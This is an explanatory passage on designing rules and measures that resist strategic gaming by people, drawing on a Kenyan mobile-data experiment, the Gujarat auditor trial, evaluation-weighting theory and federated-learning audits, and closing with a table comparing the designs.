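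To find out how easily people could change each behaviour, the researchers randomly assigned weekly challenges. One offered 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to a total of 250. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) estimates the cost c at about 0.035 cents for texts sent and 0.48 cents for calls made. By the formula above, a payment of one cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts but make only two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated patterns, such as how much call length varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

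In the final part of the experiment, people received messages offering, for example, up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. Each offer used either a standard rule or a robust one, assigned at random. Some participants knew only what the app was trying to predict, while others also saw the exact formula and a screen with sliders that calculated their payment. No one who had seen the formula for a trait later received a secret rule for the same trait.

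Disclosing the formula worsened the standard rule's performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), which is evidence that secrecy had been protecting it. The robust rule's performance worsened by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The robust rule therefore reduced the loss from disclosure by 59%, though the size of this benefit is quite uncertain (standard error 18.7 points).

The robust rule appears to have given up very little accuracy. For income, the researchers' model predicted a typical error of $3.57 for the standard rule and $3.58 for the robust one if both stayed secret. If both were disclosed, it predicted $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the robust one.

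This is the strongest evidence that a principal can reduce gaming by anticipating it, because the experiment randomly assigned people to rules that paid real money. But each challenge lasted only a week, which gave participants little time to discover or share tricks, while fraudsters may spend months trying to game a lender's rules. The researchers also measured how hard faking was among the same kind of people who later faced the rules, but a lender's future customers may differ from its past ones.

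People who described themselves as good with technology found it easier to change their recorded behaviour, so people who see the same open formula aren't equally able to use it.

### Rewarding real improvement

The Kenyan rules treat every change in behavior as gaming. That is reasonable for text messages, because sending more of them doesn't raise anyone's income. But if an exam leads a student to study, the score and the student's knowledge both rise, so reducing the exam's weight to discourage studying would be a mistake.

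Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when an evaluator can steer agents towards real improvement in *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*. Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's test and homework marks by 1 each, while an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, by 3. If the test counts for a share w of the grade and homework for the rest, studying adds 1 to the grade and copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying therefore raises the grade more when the test counts for more than two-thirds of it.

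Now suppose an hour spent obtaining leaked answers raises both marks by 2. No weighting can make studying more attractive, because the student can get the same marks in half the time by cheating. The school has to stop the leak or measure something that leaked answers don't improve.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any reasonable rule can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. So if no set of weights works, a more elaborate formula won't either. The result assumes that the principal knows how each kind of effort affects each measure, which is much easier to specify for two marks than for a hospital's measures.

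### Auditors with no stake in the result

None of these designs helps if the people who keep the record can gain by changing it, as Chicago teachers could when they gave the test to their own pupils.

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants.

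In one group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. Under the old system, auditors had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied under the new system.

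The plants then reduced their pollution. This matters more than the better records, because reporting might have become more honest while emissions stayed the same. Few studies of gaming show improvement in both the measure and the goal.

The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements. An auditor with no financial tie to the plant might still accept a bribe or skip the visit, and the repeat measurements guard against that. The second-year bonus rewarded accuracy rather than the number of violations found. Paying auditors for each violation would have given them a reason to invent some.

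The regulator or the industry must fund independent audits if individual plants don't pay their auditors directly. A principal that can't afford to audit everyone can choose whom to audit. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data, so none can inspect what the others are doing. It proposes mixing public and private tests and aiming audits at the participants that could gain most from manipulation. Its method for dividing a limited audit budget is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result.

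Kim and colleagues also warn that overly strict penalties can discourage useful cooperation. Their evidence comes from simulations and a small image-recognition task rather than from organisations with money at stake.

### Testing before launch and revising afterwards

A principal can pay people to game a scheme before it goes live. Security specialists similarly hire hackers to break into a system, and safety researchers have built small simulated worlds to expose faults in side-effect penalties.

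The Kenyan study is the closest example for schemes aimed at people. Björkegren and colleagues describe it as hiring participants to undermine the parts of the model one at a time. The weekly challenges showed which behaviours were easy to fake, so this was known before any rule relied on them. The final comparison supports using this information. But we don't know of a trial that randomly assigned public schemes or company bonuses to be tested before launch or launched untested, so for most organisations the advice to test first rests on common sense.

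Asking people how they would respond is cheaper than paying them to do it. Björkegren and colleagues also tried this in Kenya, but the answers greatly understated how much behaviours differ in difficulty to change. Calls were about 1.4 times as hard to change as texts according to the survey, and nearly 14 times as hard according to the experiment. Even so, the researchers calculate that a robust income rule based on the survey would have a typical error of $3.64 once disclosed, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a robust rule based on the experiment. If that prediction is right, using a survey would achieve about four-fifths of the experiment's improvement over the standard rule.

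Testers may miss ways to game a scheme that determined agents will find later. Testers have less time and less to gain, and they may not know the tricks that insiders use. A hospital manager knows which patients can wait in an ambulance, but an outside consultant may not think of keeping them there.

Many organisations therefore revise a rule after people have learned to game it. This works badly if they base each revision only on the latest behaviour. In the simulation where the standard rule's error was 4,198, Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly refitted the rule to the data that the previous version had produced. The error fell to 1,491, rose to 4,215 and fell again to 1,488. People faked the behaviour with the most weight, so the next rule gave it no weight. They then stopped faking it, and the following rule gave it weight again.

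Keeping the old data when revising a rule helps. In the 2020 version's simulation, Björkegren and colleagues refitted each new rule to all the data collected so far. The error fell from 3,961 under the standard rule to 8.4 after two revisions and 4.4 after three, but it took about a thousand revisions to get close to the robust rule's 1.9. Starting from a robust rule with badly estimated costs and then revising it avoided the worst early errors.

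A principal may do better to retire a measure once agents have thoroughly learned to game it. The principal could set an expiry date in advance, so that nobody has to admit failure to end the measure, or keep collecting the figure without attaching rewards to it. None of the studies here tests these suggestions. Changing a measure also breaks the comparison over time, unless the principal keeps a second figure that never affects pay, such as the patient surveys in England.

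### How the designs compare

| Design | Gaming it blocks | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent checks | False claims and altered records | Arithmetic; Chicago's retests support combining unrelated signs of cheating | More honest claims rejected; little gain if the checks share blind spots |
| Random or undisclosed criteria | Concentrating on whatever pays | Theory; in Kenya, disclosure worsened a standard rule by 23% | Risk for agents, less guidance, and an advantage for those who learn the secret |
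| Rules that anticipate the response | Cheap changes to recorded behaviour | Randomised field experiment in Kenya, with one-week challenges | Estimating the cost of faking; lower accuracy if few people game the rule |
| Weights that favour real improvement | Faking a result instead of earning it | Theory | Fails if cheating improves every measure more cheaply than real effort does |
| Auditors with no stake in the result | False reports by those who keep the record | Randomised trial in Gujarat, in which pollution also fell | Central funding and repeat measurements |
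| Paid testers before launch | Loopholes that testers can find | Used in the Kenyan experiment; otherwise mostly advice | Time and money; testers may miss what insiders know |
| Revising measures | Loopholes that appear after launch | Simulations, with poor results when revisions use only recent data | Unstable rules and broken comparisons over time |
| Retiring measures | Methods that agents have already perfected | Advice only | Loss of a useful incentive |
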